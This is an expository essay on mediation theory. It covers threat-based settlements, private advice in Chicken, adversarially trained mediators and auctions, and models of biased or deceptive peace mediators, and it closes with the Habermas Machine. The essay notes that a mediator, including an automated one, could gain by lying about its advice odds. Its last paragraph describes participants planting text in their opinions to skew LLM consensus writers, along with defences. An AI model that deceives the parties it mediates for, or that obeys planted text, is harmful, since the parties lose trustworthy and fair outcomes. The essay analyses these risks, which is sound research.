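Kalai and Kalai derive this result from axioms of efficiency, fairness and stability, and offer it as a guide for an arbitrator. Kohlberg and Neyman use the same value, extended to more than two players, to put a price on bribery. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves, and the regulator's position is worth 25% of everything they produce. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42% together, and if either one's approval is enough, about 8.5%. These figures are useful for measuring how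 tempting extortion is, but a mediator who used the same calculation to propose a settlement would be proposing something grossly unfair.

The mediator also needs to know how badly each outcome would hurt each party, and the parties have reason to lie about it. If B claims that a fight would leave it at 1 rather than −1, the value of the zero-sum game becomes 0 and the settlement moves to 5 each. Kalai and Kalai avoid the problem by covering only private information that everyone can check afterwards, such as forecasts of the weather or the market. They exclude private feelings, such as a person's enjoyment of a work of art. How much longer a union's members can bear a strike falls between the two, and would be very useful for a mediator to know.

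### Taking the point from outside

A mediator can skip the threat calculation if someone else supplies the disagreement point, such as the status quo or whatever the law would impose if the talks failed. The rows below show the same game with different disagreement points. The parties cooperate in every row, and only the payment between them differs.

| Disagreement point | A and B there | Settlement for A and B |
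|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| only A harms | 3, −3 | 8, 2 |
| only B harms | 2, 4 | 4, 6 |
| both harm | 1, −1 | 6, 4 |

If the parties are at peace and the mediator takes peace as the starting point, it proposes 5 each. It needs to know only what the parties get now and what they would get under possible agreements, not how A might hurt B. So for this part of the job, a mediator with a fixed starting point could pass the test of knowledge, which a mediator using the coco value cannot.

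If the parties are already fighting, the status quo is the last row, and the mediator proposes 6 and 4, which is again the coco value. This time the mediator has done no adversarial search, because the parties did it by fighting.

If both sides know that the mediator will use whatever conditions exist on the day the talks open, they have reason to start hurting each other in the weeks before, unless they would lose more from the fighting than they would gain in the settlement. In the table, A can expect 8 instead of 5 by harming if B holds back, and 6 instead of 4 if B doesn't. B can expect 6 instead of 5 by harming if A holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if A doesn't. This harm is real, whereas with the coco value it would have existed only in the mediator's calculations.

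The coco value has a milder version of the same fault. One of the axioms Kohlberg and Neyman list for it is that taking an option away from a player never raises that player's value. So acquiring a weapon never worsens a party's settlement and often improves it. If A had no way to harm B, A would get 4 rather than 6, so A would pay up to 2 to acquire one.

A mediator could instead base the disagreement point on conditions at some earlier date, before either side did anything. That removes the reward for last-minute harm, but it may drive away the stronger party. If A can commit to its threat, it can expect 6 by holding out, while a mediator that starts from peace offers it only the 5 it already had. A mediator that can only make proposals can't make A accept. The parties will compare any proposal with what would happen if the talks failed, and the mediator's choice of disagreement point doesn't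 change that.

If a court would reliably order both sides to stop harming each other, failed talks really would end in "both cooperate", and A would gain nothing by holding out. Weaker enforcement may have little effect. Suppose a court fines each party for harming the other. A fine of up to 4 leaves the settlement at 6 and 4, because both would still harm each other if the talks failed, and equal fines don't change the gap between them. The gap shrinks only when the fine exceeds 4, and it disappears at 6. In the regulator example, Kohlberg and Neyman suppose that a regulator who blocks approval for no valid reason expects a punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output. The value of the regulator's position is then multiplied by (1 − *c*)², so an expected punishment of half the lost output cuts it from 25% to about 6%.

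Whoever chooses the disagreement point has great power over the result. In the table, A's share ranges from 4 to 8 out of 10 depending on that choice. Erdogan and colleagues made the choice for their traders, and the software enforced it. In a divorce, a legislature or a judge has usually made it already. A language model told only to find a fair deal between two feuding neighbours would have to choose a disagreement point itself, perhaps how things stood before the fence went up, and the neighbours might not notice that it had chosen one.

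The welfare-maximising objective ranks agreements by the sum of the gains. It doesn't need a disagreement point, because subtracting the same starting values from every agreement leaves the order unchanged. But every settlement in the table adds up to 10, so the objective ranks 5 and 5 equal to 8 and 2, and someone still has to decide who pays whom.

Banning payments works in this game because no outcome gives A more than 5 unless B pays it, so A would gain nothing from its threat. Rong and Halpern note that the coco value is not always achievable without side payments. But the ban wouldn't have protected A in the trade, where B's threat worked without any money because the terms of the exchange already divide the gains.

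With more parties, a mediator that takes threats into account has many more possible conflicts to consider. Kohlberg and Neyman's method sets every group of parties against everyone else and works out who would win, and twelve parties can split into two opposing camps in 2,047 ways. If the parties also deal with each other repeatedly, it is unclear which calculation is right. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) studies two natural ways to extend the method to repeated dealings. The two always agree for two parties but can disagree for three. In the paper's tests, they usually agreed on which players were stronger but sometimes differed substantially on how much those players should receive. A designer who wanted the mediator to handle threats by formula would still have to choose the formula,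 and some parties would do better under one than the other.

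## Finding advice that the parties will follow

The settlements in the last section depend on the parties doing what they agree to. In the game where A could hurt B more than B could hurt A, both cooperated and B paid A 1. If nobody can make B pay, B does best to accept the settlement, benefit from A's cooperation and keep the money, which leaves B with 5 instead of 4.

The veto doesn't prevent this, because B agreed to the proposal before breaking its promise. A court could punish that deviation, but a mediator without that power has to choose advice that no party wants to disobey. To find it, the mediator has to work out which act of disobedience would benefit each party most if everyone else complied. This is an adversarial search on that party's behalf, even if the mediator's only objective is to maximize the total benefit.

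### Advice in the game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The first figure in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A welfare-maximising mediator would aim for both to yield, for a total payoff of 12. But if A trusts B to yield, A gets 7 by daring and only 6 by yielding, and B is in the same position. If both therefore dare, they crash and get nothing.

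Both parties would follow advice for A to dare and B to yield, because disobeying would reduce A's payoff from 7 to 6 and B's from 2 to 0. But the payoffs total only 9, of which B gets 2.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a better method in 1974. The mediator draws the advice at random and tells each party only its own part. Suppose it advises both to yield with probability *p* and uses each of the two unequal outcomes with probability *q*, so that *p* + 2*q* = 1. When A hears "yield", B may have heard either word. Weighted by the chances, obeying is worth 6*p* + 2*q* to A, and daring is worth 7*p*. A therefore obeys only if

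$$6p + 2q \ge 7p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 2q \ge p$$

This condition is an obedience constraint, and B has the same one. A party told to "dare" knows that the other was told to "yield", so it has no reason to disobey.

The total is 12*p* + 18*q*, which equals 9 + 3*p*, so the mediator maximizes it by setting *p* to 1/2, the highest value the constraint allows. The best advice that both will follow has both yield half the time and uses each unequal outcome a quarter of the time. The total is then 10.5, or 5.25 each. Advising both to dare would lower it.

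A party told to yield now knows there is a two-in-three chance that the other was told the same, and it expects 4.67 whether it obeys or not. If the mediator raised *p* any further, disobeying would be the better choice.

The advice works only because neither party knows what the other heard. If the mediator told them that both had heard "yield", both would dare. If all the advice were public, the highest total they could reach would be 9.33, which they can reach without a mediator if each dares at random a third of the time. A and B already know each other's payoffs exactly, so separating their values would achieve nothing here. The mediator has to withhold from each of them a prediction of the other's next move.

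The parties must also believe the odds. A mediator that announced these odds but always told both parties to yield would get 12 from a single meeting, which would tempt a mediator willing to mislead them.

Obedience constraints don't make advice fair. If the mediator maximized A's payoff, it would always advise A to dare and B to yield, and B would obey and get 2. The calculation is the same as before, with A's payoff in place of the total.

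### Playing against a deviator

Chicken has few enough deviations to check by hand, but a game with many moves has far too many. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) find the best mediator for such games by making it play against an opponent that looks for deviations.

The method starts with any game and adds a mediator that commits in advance to a rule for choosing its private advice. The revelation principle, a standard result, means that only advice everyone follows needs to be considered, because such advice can produce any outcome that a more complicated scheme could. The task is then to maximise the mediator's objective while ensuring that no party can gain by deviating.

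Next they replace the constraints with a penalty. Let *W* be the total payoff if everyone obeys, and let *g* be what each party would gain from its best deviation. The mediator maximises

$$W - \lambda\,(g_A + g_B)$$

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the mediator pays for leaving a party a reason to disobey. In Chicken it works out like this, with the rest of the probability split evenly between the two unequal outcomes:

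| Chance that both hear "yield" | Total | Each party's gain from disobeying | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 11.25 | 0.5 | 10.75 | 10.25 |
| 1/2 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With a multiplier of 0.5, the penalty is too small, and the mediator would choose the advice that nobody follows. With a multiplier above 0.75, such as 1, it chooses the right advice. Zhang and colleagues prove that every game they cover has a finite multiplier above which the penalised and original problems have the same solutions.

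The penalised problem is also a zero-sum game between the mediator and a "deviator". One round of it goes as follows:

1. A random draw decides, with equal chances, whether there is a deviator this time and, if so, which party it plays. The mediator doesn't learn the result.
2. The mediator chooses its advice to every party.
3. The deviator, if there is one, sees the advice to its own party and takes any action it likes. Everyone else obeys.
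4. Without a deviator, the mediator's reward rises with its objective and with the parties' payoffs. With one, the mediator loses in proportion to what the deviator's party gets. The deviator's reward is always the exact opposite of the mediator's.

The mediator's average reward over the random draws is the penalised score. The draw has to stay hidden because otherwise the mediator could give safe advice only in rounds with a deviator.

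Researchers had already developed strong methods for zero-sum games, including the programs that beat professional poker players. Zhang and colleagues ran learning methods of this kind on 23 benchmark games, including versions of Battleship, liar's dice and poker, and compared them with linear programming, the earlier exact approach. Each method had an hour to come within 1% of the payoff range of the best solution. Learning was usually faster, often more than ten times faster, though on some games neither method finished. On one game with about 700,000 positions, learning took 22 seconds to solve a problem that linear programming couldn't finish in the hour. The comparison somewhat favors learning, since its published times are the fastest across several settings.

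The mediator's objective in these tests was the sum of the players' payoffs, except in the zero-sum benchmark games. That sum never changes in a zero-sum game, so the researchers set the mediator to maximize player 1's payoff instead. They needed no other change to the method.

They also used it to design an auction in which two bidders, each with a budget of 1, compete for one item and then another. In a single second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, bidding one's true value is best, but that no longer holds when budgets are limited and a second item is still to come. Bidders bid truthfully in the learned auction, and it earned more than every second-price auction in the comparison. It gave an item away free 8% of the time, which can encourage bidders to spend their budgets early.

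Large multipliers stretch the range of rewards until neural networks can no longer learn precisely enough. For larger games, the researchers therefore test a series of target totals, asking whether the mediator can reach at least each total without leaving anyone a profitable deviation. In Chicken, the answer would be yes at 9 and 10.5 and no at 11.25, and repeatedly halving the remaining range would close in on 10.5. They used this method to train networks on a four-round auction too large for the exact approach. The auction's revenue was about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. They warn that the figure may not be exact, because a trained deviator can miss the best deviation.

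### Searching for the most profitable lie

In an auction, the most important deviation is lying about what an item is worth. Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how to sell one item for the most revenue, but no complete solution is known even for two items and two bidders. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to design auctions for such cases. One network takes the bids and allocates the items, and another sets the payments.

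They measure a bidder's temptation to lie as regret. If *v* is the bidder's true value and *u*(*b*) is its profit from reporting *b* while the others' bids stay fixed, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_{b}\, u(b) - u(v)$$

Suppose a bidder values a painting at 10, their only rival bids 6, and the winner pays their own bid. An honest bid of 10 wins but earns nothing. A bid just above 6 earns almost 4, so the regret from bidding honestly is almost 4. If the winner paid the rival's bid instead, an honest bid would earn 4, and no other bid would earn more.

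Training alternates between two loops. For each set of sample values, the inner loop starts with some false bids for each bidder and adjusts them step by step to raise that bidder's profit. The outer loop then changes the auction to raise revenue and make those false bids less profitable. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which builds on this work, notes that the starting multipliers control the trade-off between revenue and regret, much as λ does in Chicken.

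The networks of Dütting and colleagues rediscovered essentially all the known optimal auctions for several items. They also found low-regret auctions for five bidders and ten items, far more than the theory can handle. For two bidders and three items, their method took just over nine hours, compared with 69 for the linear program, and found an auction with lower regret. The objective was the seller's revenue, so the same kind of search that helps a mediator give advice both drivers will follow also helps a seller take as much as possible from honest bidders.

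Keeping the inner search weak to avoid creating a skilled liar is a bad idea, because an auction may then look honest only because the search missed the profitable lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines four families of learned auctions and finds that their usual searches consistently understate regret, in some models by a factor of several hundred. RegretFormer, with three bidders and ten items, had a regret of 0.005 under its own test settings and 0.144 under those of a rival model. For another model, with five bidders, a three-hour search put the regret about 35 times lower than a 217-hour search did. The paper proposes a better search that finds profitable lies within a few hours.

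### Mediators that act for those who delegate

In some games, no advice is useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other does, so a mediator can't use a secret draw to persuade a player to cooperate, and the only advice both will follow is to defect.

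A mediator can still help if the players let it act for them. Each player chooses whether to delegate, knowing the mediator's whole plan. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, so the threat of punishment makes cooperation stable.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a mediator can support any outcome that every player prefers to some stable outcome of the original game. If a player stays out, the mediator only has to return to that stable outcome, whereas the coco value requires it to threaten each side's most damaging attack. In Chicken, this is enough to reach the full combined payoff of 12. The mediator yields for both players if both delegate. If only one delegates, it dares for that player a third of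 the time, so the one who stayed out gets at most 4.67 instead of 6. Both players may still stay out, however. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if A expects B to stay out and defect, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects on its own, so it has no reason to delegate.

The researchers tested this with six language-model agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points. Every combination of agents played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about paying into a common pot, a trust game between an investor and a business, and a price war in which the lower price wins. Each player designed a mediator, the players voted on the designs, and each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

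On a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates, the agents averaged 0.07 without help and 0.70 with a mediator. Contracts that let players promise each other payments did a little better, at 0.80. The agents averaged 0.59 when they repeated the game with the same partner, and at most 0.32 with reputation systems. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful agents become more common, the average with mediation rose to 1.00.

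Some results were worse than the average. In the three-player game, mediation achieved less than half of the possible improvement. GPT-4o often failed to delegate when it should have, and averaged only 0.24. Many proposals were also badly designed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, delegating was a stable choice under 80–89% of the proposed mediators, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Under the remaining proposals, at least one player would have gained by staying out, which the designers had failed to predict, and cooperative aims could not make up for this flaw.

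Delegation gives up the propose-only restriction. The parties consent to the plan beforehand, but the mediator then acts, and a party that refuses has to face whatever the mediator does for the other. A harsher plan makes refusing worth very little. In Chicken, if the mediator always dared for a player who delegated alone, the other player would get at most 2, so B would gain nothing by refusing a plan that gave A 7 and B 2.

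### Whether the designer can throw the search away

A defender of these methods can reply that the adversarial search only checks the advice, so the designer can delete the search after finding advice that survives it.

This is quite convincing in Chicken. The finished mediator could be a deck of four cards. Two advise both drivers to yield, one advises A to dare and B to yield, and one advises the reverse. A dealer draws a card and privately tells each driver only their own advice. The deck contains no model of anyone and does no search, and nobody can instruct it to favour A. Someone who received only the deck would have a mediator that passes the tests of use and change. It nearly passes the test of knowledge, but anyone who knows that this is the best possible deck can infer from its proportions that a driver gains half as much by daring when the other yields (7 instead of 6) as by yielding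 when the other dares (2 instead of 0).

Learned auctions can be almost as clean, since the search for lies happens in training and the finished auction only turns bids into outcomes. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) describes RegretNet auctions, based on the design of Dütting and colleagues, in which the researchers discarded the payment network after training and kept the network that allocates the item. An exact solver then verified that no bidder could gain by lying. This gives much more assurance than a failed search for a profitable lie, and it answers the complaint of You and colleagues where it is feasible. Verification took between 21 and 100 minutes on a set of ten auctions, and exact checks become intractable as the number of items grows.

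The reply is weaker when the game changes. If daring against a driver who yields were worth 8 instead of 7, a driver who heard "yield" from the same deck would expect 5.33 from daring and 4.67 from obeying, and so would not follow the advice. The designer would have to search again. That is acceptable for a mediator that runs one recurring auction, but a mediator that handles a different dispute every day has to keep the search available, and whoever runs the search can give it a different objective, as Zhang and colleagues did for their zero-sum games.

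The mediator may also keep some adversarial skill after the deviator is deleted. In half of the training rounds, the mediator faces a deviator and earns more reward as that party's payoff falls. In Chicken this teaches it little, because it has finished speaking before anyone disobeys. In a game with several rounds, a mediator that could see signs of disobedience might learn to punish it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their mediator had learned to do this.

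In *CoopEval*, each agent used one language model to design mediators, vote on them and decide whether joining would benefit it. With language models, there is no separate search component to remove.

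## Mediators who want only peace

In Chicken, the mediator could get the highest total from a single meeting by lying about the odds of its private draw. Political scientists have studied a similar incentive in models of mediation between states, in which a mediator who wants to avoid war has a reason to lie, even though that objective is about as purely cooperative as one can be.

### Why nobody believes the peacemaker

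*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) compares two warnings. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri didn't believe it, and Britain fought. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain and would have given the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing, while Russia favoured Serbia and had no reason to exaggerate. Kydd notes that other scholars doubt this reading of Kosovo.

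Kydd's model extends Haig's problem to mediators who favour neither side. Two players divide something worth 1. With the numbers Kydd uses for his figures, player 1 holds 0.6 of it and would rather keep that than fight. Player 2 holds 0.4 and would win a war 60% of the time, so war is worth 0.6 to it, minus a cost that only player 2 knows. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. If it is below 0.2, player 2 is resolved, meaning it would rather fight than keep the status quo. Player 1 makes one offer, and player 2 accepts it or goes to war.

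The mediator has a hint about whether player 2 is resolved, which is right 60% of the time. She can pass it on to player 1 or misreport it. She loses 0.3 if there is a war, whoever wins. Suppose that player 1 believes her:

| Her hint | What she tells player 1 | Offer to player 2 | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| not resolved | not resolved | 0.50 | 20% |
| not resolved | resolved | 0.58 | 3.3% |
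| resolved | resolved | 0.58 | 5% |
| resolved | not resolved | 0.50 | 30% |

Telling player 1 that its opponent is resolved makes war less likely, whatever hint the mediator has. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say this. Player 1 can work this out, so it will ignore her.

She can become credible if she also cares about player 1's share. With these numbers, she tells the truth if the weight *b* she gives that share is between about 0.78 and 1.38, where 1 means she values it as much as player 1 does. Below that range she still lies to prevent war, and above it she hides player 2's resolve to stop player 1 from making concessions. Both limits are proportional to what war costs her, so a mediator who cares more about peace must also be more partisan to be credible. If war cost her 0.1 instead of 0.3, a weight of 0.26 would be enough.

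A mediator who is believed doesn't always reduce the risk of war. The two hints are equally likely, so the risk with an honest mediator averages 12.5%, the same as without her. Kydd concludes that mediation reduces the risk of war, but in his model this depends on what player 1 would have done without advice. A credible warning can prevent a war if player 1 would otherwise have conceded nothing. But if player 1 would have conceded everything, there was no risk to begin with, and hearing that player 2 probably won't fight can create a risk.

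The historical evidence Kydd cites mostly supports him. Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988 found that states challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally, which is consistent with allies being better at persuading them to concede. Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats rather than information.

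Researchers call the use of such leverage manipulative mediation, in contrast to formulative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions. Salmon (2012) compared the two styles in an online experiment in which 110 people from the United States and Turkey negotiated a community dispute in pairs. She randomly assigned each pair to a formulative computer mediator, a manipulative one or none. The effect of the manipulative mediator depended on the disputants' characteristics, so a designer can't assume that one style is better for everyone.

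In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd studies mediators who try to persuade two parties to trust each other. In a single round of dealings, a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective, and so is one who wants only cooperation. The mediators who succeed care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and aren't too averse to conflict. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that democracies are more credible mediators because their media are more likely to expose deception, which makes deceiving the parties riskier for them.

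### A mediator who hears both sides in private

Kydd's mediator gets her information from outside sources, such as an intelligence service. Kydd doubts that she could get it from the parties, because a party that would bluff to its opponent would also bluff to her.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show how a mediator who wants to make war as unlikely as possible can give the parties a reason to be honest. She starts with no information, favours nobody and can't enforce anything. She hears each party in private, then either proposes a division or walks away, which leads to war.

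Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, give a numerical version. Each party is strong or weak with equal probability, and only it knows which. War shrinks a prize of 1 to 0.7. A strong party takes all of that from a weak one, while two equals get 0.35 each on average. The best mediator follows these rules:

| What the parties report | What the mediator does |
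|---|---|
| both weak | proposes 0.5 each |
| one strong, one weak | proposes 0.7 for the strong and 0.3 for the weak with probability 5/8, and 0.5 each otherwise |
| both strong | proposes 0.5 each with probability 1/2, and walks away otherwise |

If everyone is honest and accepts, war happens only when two strong parties meet and the mediator walks away, so the chance of peace is 87.5%.

The even split is where the concealment happens. A strong party that knew its opponent was weak would refuse 0.5, because it could fight and get 0.7. But it also receives this proposal when its opponent is strong. When it hears "0.5 each", the chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7, so fighting is worth

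$$\frac{3}{7} \times 0.7 + \frac{4}{7} \times 0.35 = 0.5$$

It gains nothing by fighting, so it is willing to accept.

The concealment also makes it easier to keep the parties honest. A weak party that admits its weakness expects 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, it expects 0.625 against a weak opponent but only 0.25 against a strong one, because it risks being left in a war it will lose. That also averages 0.4375, so it gains nothing by lying. If the mediator always gave a strong party 0.7 against a weak one, a weak party would gain more by claiming to be strong, and the mediator would have to walk away from 80% of the meetings between strong parties to deter this. The overall chance of peace would fall to 80%.

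Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator who can only propose prevents war exactly as often as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. With the numbers above, an arbitrator would always give the strong party 0.625 against a weak one, and the strong party would have to obey despite resenting it. The mediator can't impose 0.625, so she sometimes proposes 0.7 and sometimes 0.5, averaging 0.625, and the strong party accepts both.

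Their comparison with direct talks depends on two quantities. Let *q* be the chance that a party is strong, θ what remains of the prize after a war, and *p* the strong party's share of it against a weak one. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p\theta - 1/2}{1/2 - \theta/2}$$

λ is the odds that a party is strong. γ is what a strong party gains over an even split by fighting a weak one, divided by what it loses by fighting another strong one. If λ is at least γ, an even split always keeps the peace. If λ is below γ, the mediator does strictly better than direct talks when γ is less than 1, meaning war is very costly, or when λ is more than half of γ. Otherwise direct talks can do just as well. In the example λ is 1 and γ is 4/3, so the mediator does better.

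If γ is below 1, the mediator also has to hide an opponent's weakness from a party that reports being weak. Otherwise a strong party could pretend to be weak, learn from an even split that its opponent is weak, and attack. The mediator prevents this by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak parties.

In the direct talks in this comparison, the parties send one message each at the same time, and a public random draw helps to settle what follows. Hörner and colleagues found no sign that somewhat richer exchanges would close the gap, but they can't rule out that some would.

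### Does a go-between add anything?

Fey and Ramsay (2010) reach the opposite conclusion in *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* They find that the parties' incentive to lie to a mediator cancels any advantage of having one, so every outcome a mediator can achieve is also possible if the parties talk to each other first.

Hörner and colleagues trace the disagreement to what the parties are hiding. Fey and Ramsay assume the parties have private information about what war would cost them, while Hörner and colleagues assume they have private information about who would win. This explanation is convincing because learning that a war would hurt my opponent badly tells me what it might accept but doesn't change what I would get by fighting. Learning that my opponent is weak makes war more attractive to me, so concealing that weakness is useful. In a dispute between two companies, a mediator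 would have more reason to conceal that one of them had a weak legal case than that it found lawsuits expensive.

The result also requires the mediator to act against her own objective. When both parties report that they are strong, she has to walk away half the time, even though they would both accept an even split and avoid war. Kydd thinks this isn't credible for a mediator in international relations, who wants to prevent conflict. Hörner and colleagues respond that mediators and disputants often recognise the value of committing to quit, but concede that a mediator who can't commit may do no better than direct talks.

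A computer can easily make this commitment. Casella and colleagues programmed one with the rules in the table, displayed the rules on a screen throughout, and had 72 participants, mostly students, bargain with and without it. Of the weak players, 57% admitted their weakness to the computer, compared with 31% to their opponent. But peace was no more common, prevailing in 55% of the disputes that the computer mediated and 57% of those that players negotiated directly. It prevailed in 50% when other participants acted as mediators, without a commitment to quit.

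Some wars happened because weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer walked away more often. Others happened because strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the even splits they were offered. The concealment is easily upset because it leaves a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak player in ten lies, the chance that a strong player's opponent is weak rises from 42.9% to 43.7%, and fighting becomes worth 0.503, slightly more than accepting. A strong player who cares only about the payoff should then always fight, but most accepted anyway.

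Casella and colleagues also ran sessions with 72 other participants, in which only a third of players were strong. In that case the best rules conceal nothing, but the computer still achieved less peace than direct talks (46% against 49%), so concealment wasn't the only problem. Still, they calculate that if a mediator revealed everything, acceptance would not collapse when a few people lie. In the evenly matched case, revealing everything would lower the theoretical chance of peace from 87.5% to 80%, a fairly small reduction. They did not test that version with participants.

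### Concealing and deceiving

Both mediators leave a party without information it would like to have, for the sake of peace. Agreed concealment works even though everyone understands it, while a lie by Kydd's mediator works only if player 1 misunderstands how she chooses her words. Under the published rules, a strong party offered an even split correctly believes that there is a 3/7 chance its opponent is weak. If Kydd's mediator lies and player 1 believes her, player 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that player 2 is resolved when it is really 40%.

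The parties may still disagree about whether to accept it. These are the average payoffs in the example, where direct talks means the best result that the theory allows for them:

| | Strong party | Weak party | Before a party knows its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.350 |
| Direct talks | 0.540 | 0.400 | 0.470 |
| Mediator | 0.525 | 0.4375 | 0.481 |

A strong party does no better with the mediator than by going to war, and would prefer the best direct talks. Only weak parties benefit from the mediator's concealment. But a party that doesn't yet know how strong it will be should still want the mediator, because its average payoff is highest with her. So the best time to ask for consent is before a dispute begins, for example in a contract or a treaty. Once the parties know their strength, the strong one has to give something up by consenting.

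Publishing the rules doesn't guarantee that the mediator follows them. After two reports of strength, a mediator who wants only peace would be tempted to propose an even split every time. Both parties would accept, and neither could tell from its own case that she had broken her promise to walk away sometimes. If this became known, a weak party would expect 0.5625 from claiming to be strong and only 0.4375 from telling the truth, so she could no longer rely on the reports. Somebody who saw the reports and proposals from many disputes could catch her by counting how often she walked away. But she would have to keep records of confidential admissions of weakness, which are what a strong opponent would most like to see.

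## The Habermas Machine and the power of whoever drafts the proposal

Casella and colleagues' computer could propose only three divisions of a prize. A mediator that writes its proposals in ordinary language has far more options, and so more room to favour somebody. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions, is one such mediator. Its builders named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

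The machine can only make proposals. It writes a statement for the group, and the members can criticise it, vote for a different one or ignore it. They write to the machine in private and never talk to each other, which mediators call a caucus.

### An election with predicted votes

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on groups of about five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

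1. Each member writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements for the group.
3. A smaller model reads one member's paragraph and predicts how that member would rank the 16 drafts. It does this for every member.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. It compares the drafts in pairs, and if the results run in a circle, it gives precedence to the larger majorities.
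5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. The members criticise that statement in private. The machine drafts revisions, and the members rank those too.

The smaller model is a counterpart model of everyone in the group, and the machine uses it to find what they will endorse. The researchers trained it on the rankings of earlier participants. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), credits the simulated election more than any other part of the system for the statements that people endorsed highly. The smaller model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that was not trained on such rankings.

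In the trade between A and B, writing A's values ten times larger changed which deal had the highest sum. Rankings avoid this problem because the Schulze method never compares how strongly two people feel. The follow-up adds that a system that compared strength of feeling would reward people for exaggerating.

### What the trials found

In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs, and this comparison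 left out the round of criticism.

Opinions also converged. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. So the group statement seems to have had an effect that reading other people's views alone did not.

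The machine gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the text.

These results are from 2024, and the researchers collected the data in 2023 with models that were already old. They replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Work in 2026 has mostly reused earlier data or built new systems, so the evidence that the Habermas Machine beats human mediators still comes mainly from the original trial.

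### Critics and successors

Some critics reject consensus as the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may work against the idea it is named after. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choices of target, training data and voting method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, saying that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without sharing every view in it.

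*Agora* (2026) reports concerns that language models could concentrate "interpretive power" when they draft summaries of what the public thinks. In its system, people practise finding consensus themselves, with AI personas based on real human voices.

Participants can attack the mediator too. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used opinions from a 2023 UK experiment to test ready-made language models that write consensus statements. Participants could amplify one view, erase another or change the subject by planting text in their opinions. Combining attack detection, a more structured format for opinions and further training greatly reduced the distortion, though better detectors may also encourage cleverer attacks.

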